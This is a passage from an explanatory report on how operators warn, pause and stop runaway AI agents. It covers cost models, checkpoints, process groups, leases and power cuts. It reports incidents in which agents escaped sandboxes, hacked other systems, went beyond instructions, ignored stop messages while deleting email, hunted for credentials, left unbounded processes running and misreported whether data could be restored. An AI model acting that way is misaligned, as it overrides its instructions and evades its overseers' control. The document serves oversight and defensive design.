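A more practical objection is that a proved bound may be far too high to protect anyone. If every check in the five-step plan passes on the first try, the run takes five attempts, but the bound allows 45. The proof also holds only if each attempt ends, and a runaway agent may never end one. Each attempt therefore needs its own limit, which largely determines the bill. At the uncached price used earlier, 45 attempts of ten turns each cost up to $19.80 in input. With 100 turns each, they cost up to $1,818, which few owners would consider safe even though the run is certain to end.

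Like low spending caps, tighter limits cut off useful work that takes longer than expected. For some agents, a limit on the whole run makes no sense. An agent that monitors a server, for example, is supposed to keep running, so its developer can limit only what it does in response to each event.

A high bound can still be useful for planning. An owner who can't accept a possible bill of $1,818 can allow fewer turns or repairs, or add a cap that reserves money before each call. If the cap is lower than the calculated maximum, the owner knows from the start that the run may end before the task is finished, and can arrange for the agent to save its work.

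The software by Bhardwaj and colleagues reserves part of the time limit for the worker to write down what it has done. With a limit of 15 minutes and a reserve of two, the worker has to stop its task after 13 minutes. The final check may still run past the limit because the software never interrupts a check before its own timeout. By default, that timeout is as long as the limit for the whole run, so a run with a 15-minute limit could take up to 30 minutes.

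## Pausing first, then stopping

When a loop detector raises an alarm, the operator can let the run continue, pause it or stop it. Pausing suspends the run and keeps its state so that it can resume. Stopping ends the run and everything it started, and nothing resumes automatically. An operator who escalates uses these measures from mildest to most severe, moving to the next when a set condition arises or a deadline passes.

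The main reason to pause first is that the alarm may be wrong. In the earlier example, only 15% of a detector's alarms were right, so an operator who stopped every flagged run would usually be stopping a healthy one. Stopping a run can destroy hours of work, while pausing it mostly just delays it. But a pause lasts until somebody ends it, and that person may be asleep, or abroad with a poor connection, as Albergotti was. The operator therefore needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers.

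### What each response costs

Suppose that 15% of alarms are right and that a person takes 30 minutes to reply. A runaway agent costs $833 a minute, the accounting agent's rate. Stopping a healthy run loses $2,000 of work, and pausing one costs $5 a minute in delay. Suppose also that a pause or stop takes effect at once and that the person always judges the run correctly.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is right | Cost if it is wrong | Expected cost |
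|---|---|---|---|
| Let it run until the reply | 30 × $833 ≈ $25,000 | $0 | 0.15 × $25,000 = $3,750 |
| Stop it at once | $0 | $2,000 | 0.85 × $2,000 = $1,700 |
| Pause it until the reply | $0 | 30 × $5 = $150 | 0.85 × $150 ≈ $128 |

Pausing is by far the cheapest option. It would remain so if the delay cost ten times as much, or if either the runaway's spending or the loss from a wrong stop were a tenth as large.

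A slow, cheap loop changes the order. On the worst days, Albergotti's agent spent about $100 a day, or 7 cents a minute. Letting such an agent run for 30 minutes has an expected cost of 31 cents, while pausing it still costs $128 and stopping it $1,700. The most expensive response has become the cheapest. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is right, *r* the runaway's cost per minute and *d* the cost of delay per minute, pausing beats letting the agent run only if

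*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *d*.

The time to reply cancels out. With the assumed figures, *r* has to exceed 0.85 × $5 / 0.15, or about $28 a minute. Few single agents spend that much. At the uncached price used earlier, the hundredth turn of a run costs $0.80, so an agent that takes six such turns a minute spends $4.80. For an agent like this, a warning is a better first response than a pause, as long as someone is waiting for the result. Nobody was waiting for the result of Albergotti's agent, and even if the delay had cost him 1 cent a minute, the threshold would have been about 6 cents a minute and a pause would have been justified.

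A pause also becomes expensive if it lasts too long. Suppose it is night and the delay costs nothing, but the paused run occupies rented servers at $2 a minute, whether or not the alarm was right. The cost of holding the run reaches the $1,700 expected cost of a stop after

1,700 / 2 = 850 minutes,

or just over 14 hours. Beyond that point, it would have been cheaper to stop the run at the start. During the day, when a delay to a healthy run also costs $5 a minute, the expected total is 0.85 × $5 + $2 = $6.25 a minute, and the limit falls to 272 minutes, about four and a half hours.

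Money already spent on waiting is gone, so the operator should also consider how likely a reply still is. At $2 a minute, another hour costs $120, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a reply within that hour is above 120/1,700, or about 7%.

The most important assumption is that the reviewer judges correctly. If the reviewer wrongly resumes a runaway agent, another 30 minutes of running costs another $25,000. At that rate, pausing is more expensive than stopping if the reviewer resumes more than about 42% of real runaways.

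Some reviewers may be that careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If a reviewer missed 86% of runaways, pausing would cost about $3,370 in the example, twice as much as stopping.

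The study probably overstates the problem for pauses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product. Permission requests are also frequent and mostly harmless. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of them, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People apparently pay more attention when a decision is rarer and covers more. A request to resume a run should therefore be rare too, and it should show the repeated steps and the money spent so far.

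### Four states and the moves between them

A program outside the agent can keep each run in one of four states: running, warned, paused or stopped. In the warned state, the agent keeps working while the program notifies the agent's owner of the alarm and starts a timer. The program may also prompt the agent to summarise its progress, which ended most of the loops in *RADAgent*. While a run is paused, the program sends no model calls and carries out no tool calls. A stopped run is never resumed.

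The table gives example settings for a coding agent, with limits based on the costs above.

| Change | Trigger | Deadline for a reply | Who may resume normal running | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running to warned | The loop detector raises an alarm | 10 minutes | The owner, or the program if the repetition ends | The program pauses the run |
| Running or warned to paused | The warning expires, spending exceeds $28 a minute during an alarm, or the run reaches its hard cap | 4.5 hours by day, 14 hours at night | The owner or the person on call, but not the agent | The program stops the run |
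| Paused to running | An authorised person approves | None | Already running | The run continues under its limits |
| Paused to stopped | The deadline passes, a person confirms the loop, or the run needs a third pause | None | Nobody | The run stays stopped |
| Any state to stopped | A person orders it, or the agent attempts an action on a list of forbidden ones | None | Nobody | The run stays stopped |

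The hard cap pauses the run because the task may need only one more step. The earlier run needed $40 but hit its cap at $39. If the program had saved its state, the owner could have raised the cap and finished the work for another dollar.

The agent can't resume itself, because a stuck agent may rate its next attempt as likely to work. A run is also limited to two pauses, because otherwise a hurried owner could keep approving it every time it paused.

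If nobody responds by a deadline, the system takes a default action automatically. This is most useful at night and on holidays, when a system that only sends messages would let a runaway agent continue or leave a paused run on rented servers for weeks.

### What a pause must preserve

A run can resume only from a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything the program needs to continue. The checkpoint should include the conversation history, the files the agent was changing, the remaining budget and a list of actions the agent has begun. The easiest time to save one is between turns, after the program has recorded the last tool result and before it sends the next model call.

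If an alarm comes in the middle of a turn, the provider will usually still charge for the model call in progress, so the program should keep the money reserved until the actual cost is known. It can save the model's reply, but shouldn't carry out any tool request in it until someone resumes the run. At the accounting agent's rate, each extra minute before a pause takes effect adds an expected cost of 0.15 × $833 = $125, about as much as the whole pause costs in the example.

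A tool call in progress is harder to handle. Suppose an agent has ordered a payment of $500, and the program pauses before the bank's confirmation arrives. If the program repeats the order when the run resumes, it may pay twice, but if it skips the order, the payment may never be made. The program can give each action a unique number and record that number before sending the request. After the pause, it can check with the bank whether an order with that number exists. Some services also ignore a second request with the same number, so repeating it is safe.

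In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends keeping a record of this kind, which database engineers call a journal, along with versioned data and read-only backups. He describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to the missing folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in that folder.

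A pause halfway through would have saved the remaining files. But the agent's history would still have contained the mistake about the folder, so resuming the run would have destroyed them. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need to happen outside the agent. A person or a separate program should therefore compare the checkpoint with the actual files before a run resumes.

Credentials can also expire during a pause. If an access token is valid for one hour and the run resumes after three, the agent's next command fails, and the model tries to fix the error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings for other credentials. The program should renew the agent's own credentials before the model continues. If it can't, it should leave the run paused and tell the owner.

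Automatic retries can undo a stop. Many job schedulers restart a program that ends without a result, and if the scheduler loads the latest checkpoint, it also restores the loop. The program should record the stop outside the run, and every start or retry should check that record first. The program should write the record before it ends any process, because otherwise a retry could start before the record exists.

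The program can use the same record to handle late replies. Suppose the owner finds a message after five hours and presses "resume", but the run stopped half an hour earlier. The program should resume a run only if its state is still "paused", and it should check and change the state in a single step, as with a shared budget. If the work is still useful, a person can start a new run with its own budget and give it the saved files without the old history.

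### Asking first and forcing later

Operating systems have used a two-stage stop for decades. On Unix-like systems, a signal called SIGTERM is a request for a process to end. The process can save its data and close its files first, or ignore the request. A second signal, SIGKILL, ends the process before it can respond. Software that manages other programs commonly sends SIGTERM, waits, and then sends SIGKILL to whatever is still running. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, waits 30 seconds by default.

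An agent may need longer than that, because a single model call can take more than 30 seconds. The agent still gets a short, fixed time to write down what it has done, and the program then ends it whether or not it has finished. Foster points out that termination in the process model is "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed". The warned and paused states give the operator time to decide whether the process should end at all.

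Unix also has signals that suspend and resume a process, but these don't pause a whole run. The model provider still finishes the current call, and a server the agent has rented still costs money.

Forced termination can also easily target too many processes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mentions an internal model whose search commands had got stuck, making every new command hang. The model tried to send SIGKILL to every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it had any effect.

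US stock markets offer a precedent for the pause. According to *Stock market circuit breakers*, a guide from the US securities regulator (the SEC), all trading halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% causes another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts apply only if the fall occurs before 3:25 p.m.

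Individual stocks have a rule that resembles the warned state. Each stock has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

These rules need no judgement during a crisis, because everyone knows the thresholds in advance. They also prevent endless pauses. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Sidley Austin, notes that the 7% halt can happen only once a day, so trading doesn't stop repeatedly when the index hovers around that level. The limit of two pauses in the table likewise keeps an agent from being paused repeatedly.

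However, a paused agent should not resume automatically, as a market does. Markets reopen because a closed market harms everybody who needs to trade, and the halt has given traders time to reconsider. Suspending an agent doesn't fix its loop, so a run that resumed after 15 minutes without any review or repair would probably do the same thing again.

### Agents that hand control back

Claude Code already escalates to a person in some cases. In its auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, three blocks in a row or 20 in one session pause auto mode, and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for permission. When the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either threshold.

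This rule counts blocked actions, not repeated ones, so an agent that reads the same harmless file 50 times would never trigger it. The rule is useful here mainly as an example of how a product handles uncertain alarms.

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If such errors are independent, a session with 100 harmless actions has about a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic cites wrong blocks as a reason to let a session continue after the first block, so that the agent only has to try again after a false alarm. At the payroll company Gusto, an early user, about 10% of sessions include a block, so ending sessions at the first block would have stopped about one in ten. Even repeated blocks are weak evidence of danger. According to Anthropic, they usually mean that the reviewing model lacks information about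 the user's systems, which the user can supply.

Anthropic originally designed Claude Code to end an unattended run once it reached either threshold. According to the current documentation, the blocked action now doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This prevents a series of false alarms from ending a good run, but it also lets an agent keep proposing forbidden actions, and running up charges, until some other limit ends the run. Developers who use auto mode without supervision therefore still need a spending cap or a turn limit.

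A missing verdict is different from a block. When Anthropic's server reviews the actions and returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it can end the agent's current turn, as in the table.

OpenAI monitors an internal model that works on one task for very long periods. The monitor examines the whole sequence of actions, because actions that look acceptable individually may not look acceptable together. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

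### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has also paused much larger operations. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could resume.

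OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other work was paused for longer, and on 18 August the largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving an upcoming model named Astra were still on hold.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The alarm was right, and staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but they decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Stopping it might not have prevented the July breach.

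The evaluation continued in June despite doubts, but OpenAI has since made pausing the default. Its monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a requirement to pause immediately, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording.

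Under this rule, the activity can still run for an hour after the system detects it. At the accounting agent's rate, that hour would cost $50,000. OpenAI may have good reason to wait, because idling a large training cluster costs far more than $5 a minute. If alarms are right 15% of the time, pausing first is worthwhile only when the harm per minute is more than 5.7 times the cost of the pause per minute. That argument works for a loop that wastes money at a steady rate, but it is weaker for a break-in, where most of the damage can happen in the first few minutes.

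The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause would therefore have begun about 20 September, so NDTV's date of 2 September for the incident may be an error.

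The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, before ending its pause in training, OpenAI fixed previously unknown flaws that teams of agents had found while trying to break out of their restricted environments. The company also barred internet access. An operator can likewise require that a single agent's run resume only after somebody has found and repaired the cause of the loop.

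### The stop function in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding or research agent usually falls outside this category.

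The requirement for a safe state fits a staged stop better than an abrupt one. A system that halts halfway through a transfer, after money has left one account but before it reaches the other, is not in a safe state. But Article 14 doesn't prescribe warnings, deadlines or an automatic stop. It requires that a person be able to stop the system, but doesn't cover what happens when that person is away. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which is relevant to anyone who approves requests by habit.

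The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

### When to stop at once

The cost comparison measures a runaway agent's harm as money that adds up minute by minute, but some harm happens all at once and can't be undone. Vanlightly gives the example of an email that the wrong person has already read.

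A case at OpenAI shows how quickly publication can become irreversible. The company told a long-running model to share its results from a public benchmark only in an internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. After an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and made a public submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

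A warning would be the wrong response to an agent that is trying to break out, because it lets the agent continue. A pause would have halted this model as fast as a stop, so the case for an immediate stop depends on what a pause leaves in place. A script the agent started may keep running while the agent is suspended. If a malicious web page has redirected the agent, the checkpoint preserves the page's instructions. A reviewer may also resume the run by mistake.

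The last risk alone can be decisive. Suppose a reviewer wrongly resumes one runaway in ten, and each of those then does irreversible damage of *H* dollars. With the earlier figures, an immediate stop is cheaper than a pause if

0.15 × 0.1 × *H* + 128 > 1,700,

which means that *H* is more than about $105,000. An agent that can delete a customer database or send large payments could easily do that much damage. For such an agent, the operator should accept losing $2,000 of work fairly often.

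An immediate stop can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. If it interrupts an agent while it is updating a ledger, the half-finished entry may be worse than either the old or the new one. A safer method is to block all new actions that could change anything outside the run, finish or reverse the one in progress, and then stop the run. The program can keep a copy of the run's state for the investigation without letting anyone resume from it.

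Even this is too late if the first harmful action is also the first sign of trouble, as a bad entry in the accounting agent's ledger could have been. Actions like that need approval before they happen, or a backup that makes them reversible. Vanlightly recalls that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's production database and told him it couldn't be restored. The user, Jason Lemkin, tried anyway and got his data back.

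## Ending leftover processes, and cutting the power

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily end the scripts, scheduled jobs and sub-agents it started. These leftover processes can be easy to end once somebody knows about them, but the agent may never have mentioned them.

### Four attempts to start a loop

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents used OpenClaw, the open-source assistant described earlier. Each had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that ran day and night on a provider's server. The agents could run any command on these machines. In one case study, someone other than the owner tried four times to draw two agents, Ash and Flux, into an endless loop.

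In the first attempt, the user asked Ash to look for recently changed files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked at longer and longer intervals for about three minutes, and finished. According to the paper, all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of resources, but this one seems reasonable.

In the second, the user asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. Ash started two shell scripts (short programs of system commands), one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed several problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. It left both scripts running and offered to build a more scalable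 version.

In the third, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. Ash identified the mistake but didn't intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

In the fourth, the user told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, although the user had asked only for a conversation. Flux also set up a recurring job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

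A false alarm prompted these tests. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down one of them, Flux. But there was no loop, because a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. A pause would have given the owner time to notice the user's messages. An agent named Flux took part in the later tests, so the shutdown probably wasn't permanent.

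These are single attempts with two agents that used the same model, so they don't show how often agents leave processes behind. Software faults also often kept scheduled jobs from starting during the study, so the agents might have left more behind with a working scheduler.

### Too slow for a spending cap

Over nine days, the conversation used an average of

60,000 / (9 × 24) ≈ 280 tokens an hour.

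The agents used the model Kimi K2.5, but at the Claude Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, 60,000 tokens would cost $0.24 if all were input and $1.20 if all were output. Even at the higher figure, the conversation would take 75 days to reach a $10 cap.

The conversation may have used more than 60,000 tokens, because OpenClaw sends an agent's instruction files to the model on every turn and the count may not include them. Even so, its cost would have been hard to notice among the agents' routine spending. By default, OpenClaw starts a turn every 30 minutes so that the agent can check whether anything needs attention, or 432 turns in nine days. If each turn reads just 5,000 tokens, one agent's routine checks use 2.16 million tokens, 36 times the 60,000 counted for the conversation.

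A spending cap would miss the two scripts because they never call a model. A loop detector that compares the agent's tool calls would find no repetition, since the agent only had to start each script once.

A limit of 20 messages would have ended the conversation, and an end date would have stopped Flux's recurring job. Somebody would have had to find the scripts and stop them, or arrange beforehand for them to stop when the run ended.

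### Ending everything a run started

The obvious method, listing the agent's child processes, then their children, and ending them one by one, can miss some. If a child process has already ended, its orphaned children no longer appear under the agent. New processes can also start while the program is working through its list. If the list contains processes 101, 102 and 103, and 103 starts 104 just before the program ends 103, then 104 keeps running.

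Putting the processes in a group from the start is more reliable. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (2026) describes an agent framework that runs each shell command in a new session, so the command and its children form a process group. On a stop or timeout, the framework sends SIGTERM to the whole group, then SIGKILL if anything in the group survives a short wait. To test this, the developers start a real child process, interrupt the run and check that the process no longer exists. They don't rely on the run's status, because a run can be marked as cancelled while its process is still active.

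A process can leave its group by starting a new session, as many background services do. Linux also has a stricter kind of group, the control group. A new process joins its parent's control group, and starting a new session doesn't remove it. Brauner (2021) proposed a control file that ends such a group in one operation. When a program writes "1" to the file, Linux sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and in any groups below it, including processes that start during the operation. systemd, which manages services on many Linux machines, can also end any processes left in a service's control group when the service stops.

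A similar file suspends the whole group. *Documentation/cgroup-v2*, a proposed addition to the Linux documentation, warns that anyone who can write to this file can suspend every process in the group, including those they couldn't otherwise control. An agent therefore shouldn't have write access to either file if the group contains other people's processes.

Neither kind of group includes work that another program starts for the agent. If an agent adds a job to the system's schedule, the scheduler starts that job later, outside the agent's group. A rented server or a cloud job isn't on the same machine at all. A full stop therefore takes several steps:

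1. Record the stop outside the run, so that no retry or late approval can restart it.
2. Delete the scheduled jobs that the run created, and turn off any rule that restarts its program.
3. Let any half-finished outside action, such as a transfer, finish or reverse it, then revoke the run's credentials.
4. End the run's process group or control group.
5. Cancel its sub-agents and cloud jobs and shut down its rented servers, using the operator's own account.
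6. Check that the processes have gone, the schedule is empty and the charges have stopped.

If the operator ends the processes before turning off the restart rule, the program may be back within seconds.

Cancelling sub-agents can depend on the exact command. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, a user who sends "/stop" in the chat cancels the current work and the whole tree of active sub-agents below it. A program that uses the ordinary abort function without naming a run doesn't cancel any sub-agents. Commands that the agent deliberately started as independent background jobs survive in both cases. Sub-agents also keep working after their parent finishes normally or times out. By default, each session can have five active sub-agents, and the tree can be five levels deep. A full tree would contain

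5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents.

After a "/stop", OpenClaw reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it couldn't, and treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. This is more useful than a general success message because the operator knows when there are still sub-agents to find.

After a crash, software can find leftover processes only if it recorded them beforehand. *Recovery after a hard Gateway stop* describes how OpenClaw does this for the Codex processes it starts. OpenClaw saves the identity of each process and its parent before the new process can begin a turn. If it saved the record afterwards, a crash before the save could leave an unrecorded process. Later, OpenClaw looks for recorded processes whose parent is no longer running and cleans them up.

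TanStack's *Durable Runs*, from a toolkit for web developers, describes a similar cleanup program for runs whose users never come back. The program checks whether the agent has finished by itself and shuts down the run if necessary. Without it, a sandbox could run forever on a job whose output nobody will read.

### Revoking credentials

An operator who can't find a leftover process may still be able to make it harmless by revoking its key for the model provider. If each run has its own key, revoking it blocks further model calls by every script and sub-agent that uses it, on any machine. OpenClaw also won't resume interrupted work after a restart if the owner has changed the shared password or token since the work began.

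Revoking a key is less useful when several runs share it, because they all lose access together. Some access tokens stay valid until they expire, so a token with an hour left may keep working for that hour. The operator also has to revoke any other credentials the agent found or created during the run.

Some leftover processes need no credentials. Ash's scripts only read and wrote a local file, so they would have kept running even if the owner had revoked every key. A rented server also keeps running, and adding to the owner's bill, after the agent loses the key it used to rent it.

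### Permission that expires

All of these steps require somebody to realise that the run should end. A lease removes that requirement, because it is permission to run that expires unless somebody renews it.

Suppose an owner has an agent monitor prices from a rented server that costs $2 an hour. The owner renews the job's 24-hour lease at 9 a.m. on Saturday, then goes on holiday and forgets about the job. When the lease expires at 9 a.m. on Sunday, a program outside the agent deletes the scheduled job, ends the process group and shuts down the server. The job has cost at most $48 since the renewal. With a one-week lease, it could have cost $336. A one-hour lease would limit the waste to $2, but the owner would have to renew it 24 times a day, and one missed renewal would end a useful job.

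The lease works only while the program that enforces it is running. ConnectOnion's framework checks the lease while it collects a command's output. If the framework crashes, those checks presumably stop, but the command may keep running. A separate program, preferably on another machine, should also check the lease.

Claude Code has a simple version of this idea. Anthropic says a recurring task in a session expires seven days after it is created. It runs one last time and then deletes itself, which limits how long a forgotten loop can last. The limit was originally three days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*. A task that runs every five minutes can run 2,016 times in seven days. If each run reads 25,000 tokens at the uncached price used earlier, the total is about $202, compared with $86 over three days.

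A seven-day limit would have ended Flux's recurring job before the conversation's ninth day, but not the conversation itself, which continued through ordinary chat messages.

A lease fails if the agent can renew it. Claude Code lets users set up a loop in which the agent chooses when to wake up next, between one minute and one hour later. If the agent neither schedules another round nor ends the loop, Claude Code wakes it once more after about 20 minutes, and the loop ends if it again schedules nothing. This catches an agent that has forgotten the loop, but a stuck agent can keep scheduling rounds until the seven-day expiry. Anthropic advises users who need more time to cancel a recurring task and create it again. The agent has the tools to do both, so without a rule against it, it could presumably extend its own task in the same way.

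The same problem arises if a background timer renews the lease as long as the agent's program is running, because the renewals then show only that the program hasn't crashed. Renewal should instead depend on the owner or on a check the agent can't alter, such as a set of tests, and should require a credential the agent doesn't have. A limit on renewals also helps. With a 24-hour lease and at most six renewals, the run ends within seven days even if somebody renews it out of habit.

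### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer ends or restarts a program that fails to reset it in time. OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* describes one for its central program, the Gateway. If the Gateway's main thread makes no progress for five minutes, a second thread ends the program with SIGKILL, because a frozen program can't respond to SIGTERM. A supervisor such as systemd then restarts the Gateway, and eligible interrupted runs continue.

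This watchdog timer protects users from a frozen assistant but does little against a runaway agent, because "progress" here only means that the program is still working. Ash and Flux could have exchanged messages for years without triggering it. If the timer did expire during a loop, the restart could bring the loop back. A watchdog for runaway agents should reset only when the agent makes measurable progress on its task, and the run should stay stopped when the timer expires.

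### The inbox and the Mac mini

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that she had run to her computer to stop an OpenClaw agent from deleting her email (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had told the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compact the history, and the summary left out her instruction.

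The screenshot shows the agent running one deletion command after another. At 6:01 p.m. she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she went to the Mac mini it was running on.

Yue stopped the agent with a software command and didn't have to cut the power. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a message in which she told the agent she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host". She had no way to give that command from her phone.

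She may have been able to stop the agent by sending only the word "stop". Commenters on Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* point out that OpenClaw already had a built-in response to that message. Her longer messages apparently reached the model as ordinary text. Shortly afterwards, in test release 2026.2.24, OpenClaw added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and other phrases, and allowed for punctuation after them. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her messages.

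A longer list makes the same accident less likely, but a frightened user may still write an unlisted phrase such as "leave my emails alone". By default, OpenClaw passes such a message to the running agent before its next model call, and the agent may ignore it. A stop button doesn't depend on the user's wording, and it should also bypass the model. For some background processes, OpenClaw still tells users to ask the agent to run the kill command, which doesn't help if the agent has stopped following instructions.

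The agent later reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. The public evidence is mainly Yue's own posts and screenshots, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents the case as her account. She had no obvious reason to invent the incident, since she called it a "rookie mistake".

### When to cut the power

Cutting the power is useful when the owner can't give a software command or can't trust its result. A leftover script that keeps starting copies of itself can overload a machine until the owner can't start the program that would end them. An agent with administrator rights, which some agents in *Agents of Chaos* had, can also change the programs that list and end processes, either by mistake or because of a malicious instruction on a web page. The owner then can't rely on an empty process list, but cutting the power still stops everything running on the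 machine.

The owner can unplug a desktop computer. A laptop has a battery, so the owner usually has to hold down the power button for several seconds. Disconnecting the network is often a better first step. If the agent uses a model on a provider's servers, it can't get its next instruction without a connection. Disconnecting would have stopped the deletion of Yue's emails, because the commands also had to reach the mail service over the network. It also leaves the computer's files and memory intact, which helps anyone who later investigates. However, local scripts keep running, and so does an agent whose model runs on the same machine.

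Companies can switch off a single server remotely, either through a power strip with network-controlled sockets or through a small management computer inside the server that works even when the main system is frozen. But both controls run software on a network, so an agent that could reach them might turn its machine back on or turn off someone else's. The controls should be on a separate network, and the agent's machine should never store their passwords.

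Ash and Flux ran on virtual machines at a cloud provider, so their owner had no plug to pull. The closest equivalent is shutting down the virtual machine from the provider's control panel. This works from outside the machine's operating system, so it doesn't matter what the agent has changed inside. The owner has to keep the control panel login away from the agent.

Many data centres also have an emergency power-off, a button that cuts the electricity to a whole room, including the supply from its backup batteries. It is mainly meant to protect people from fire and electric shock. Switching off only the mains would leave the machines running, because the batteries take over at once and generators usually follow. The button stops every machine in the room, including those other people are using.

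According to British Airways, an engineer disconnected the power at a data centre in 2017, and the power then came back in an uncontrolled way and damaged the equipment. The failure disrupted travel for about 75,000 passengers, and the airline's parent company estimated the cost at about £80 million. Nobody was trying to stop a program, and most server rooms are less critical than an airline's, but the case shows how much cutting the power can harm other people.

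Whether a power cut is worth its cost depends on the alternative. Let *r* be what the runaway costs per minute, *t* the number of minutes by which a power cut is faster than a software stop, and *D* the damage from the cut. Cutting the power is cheaper if

*r* × *t* > *D*.

If cutting the power stops a runaway agent 20 minutes sooner but causes $5,000 of damage on a shared machine, it saves money only when the agent costs more than $250 a minute. The accounting agent, at $833 a minute, was above that threshold, while Albergotti's agent, at 7 cents a minute, was far below it. Even for the accounting agent, revoking its keys might have been just as fast and done less damage. The case for cutting the power is stronger when the harm is irreversible, such as when an agent is breaking into other systems and the operator no longer trusts the software that should stop it.

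The reports of the incidents described so far don't mention anyone cutting the power to stop an agent. Cutting the power remains a precaution for a situation that these agents didn't cause.

### What a power cut leaves running

A sudden loss of power erases whatever was only in memory, including unsaved work and evidence of what the agent was doing. It can also leave a file half-changed. Most databases can recover from this by themselves, but an ordinary script that moves files usually can't.

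The agent may also restart when power returns. Many servers can be set to turn on automatically, and the system then starts its usual services. According to OpenClaw's documentation, OpenClaw checks for runs that a crash or forced stop left unfinished and prompts the agent to inspect the current state and continue. A power cut would presumably count as a crash. If Yue had unplugged a computer running the current version, the agent might have resumed work on her inbox when she plugged it in again. The version she used in February may have behaved differently.

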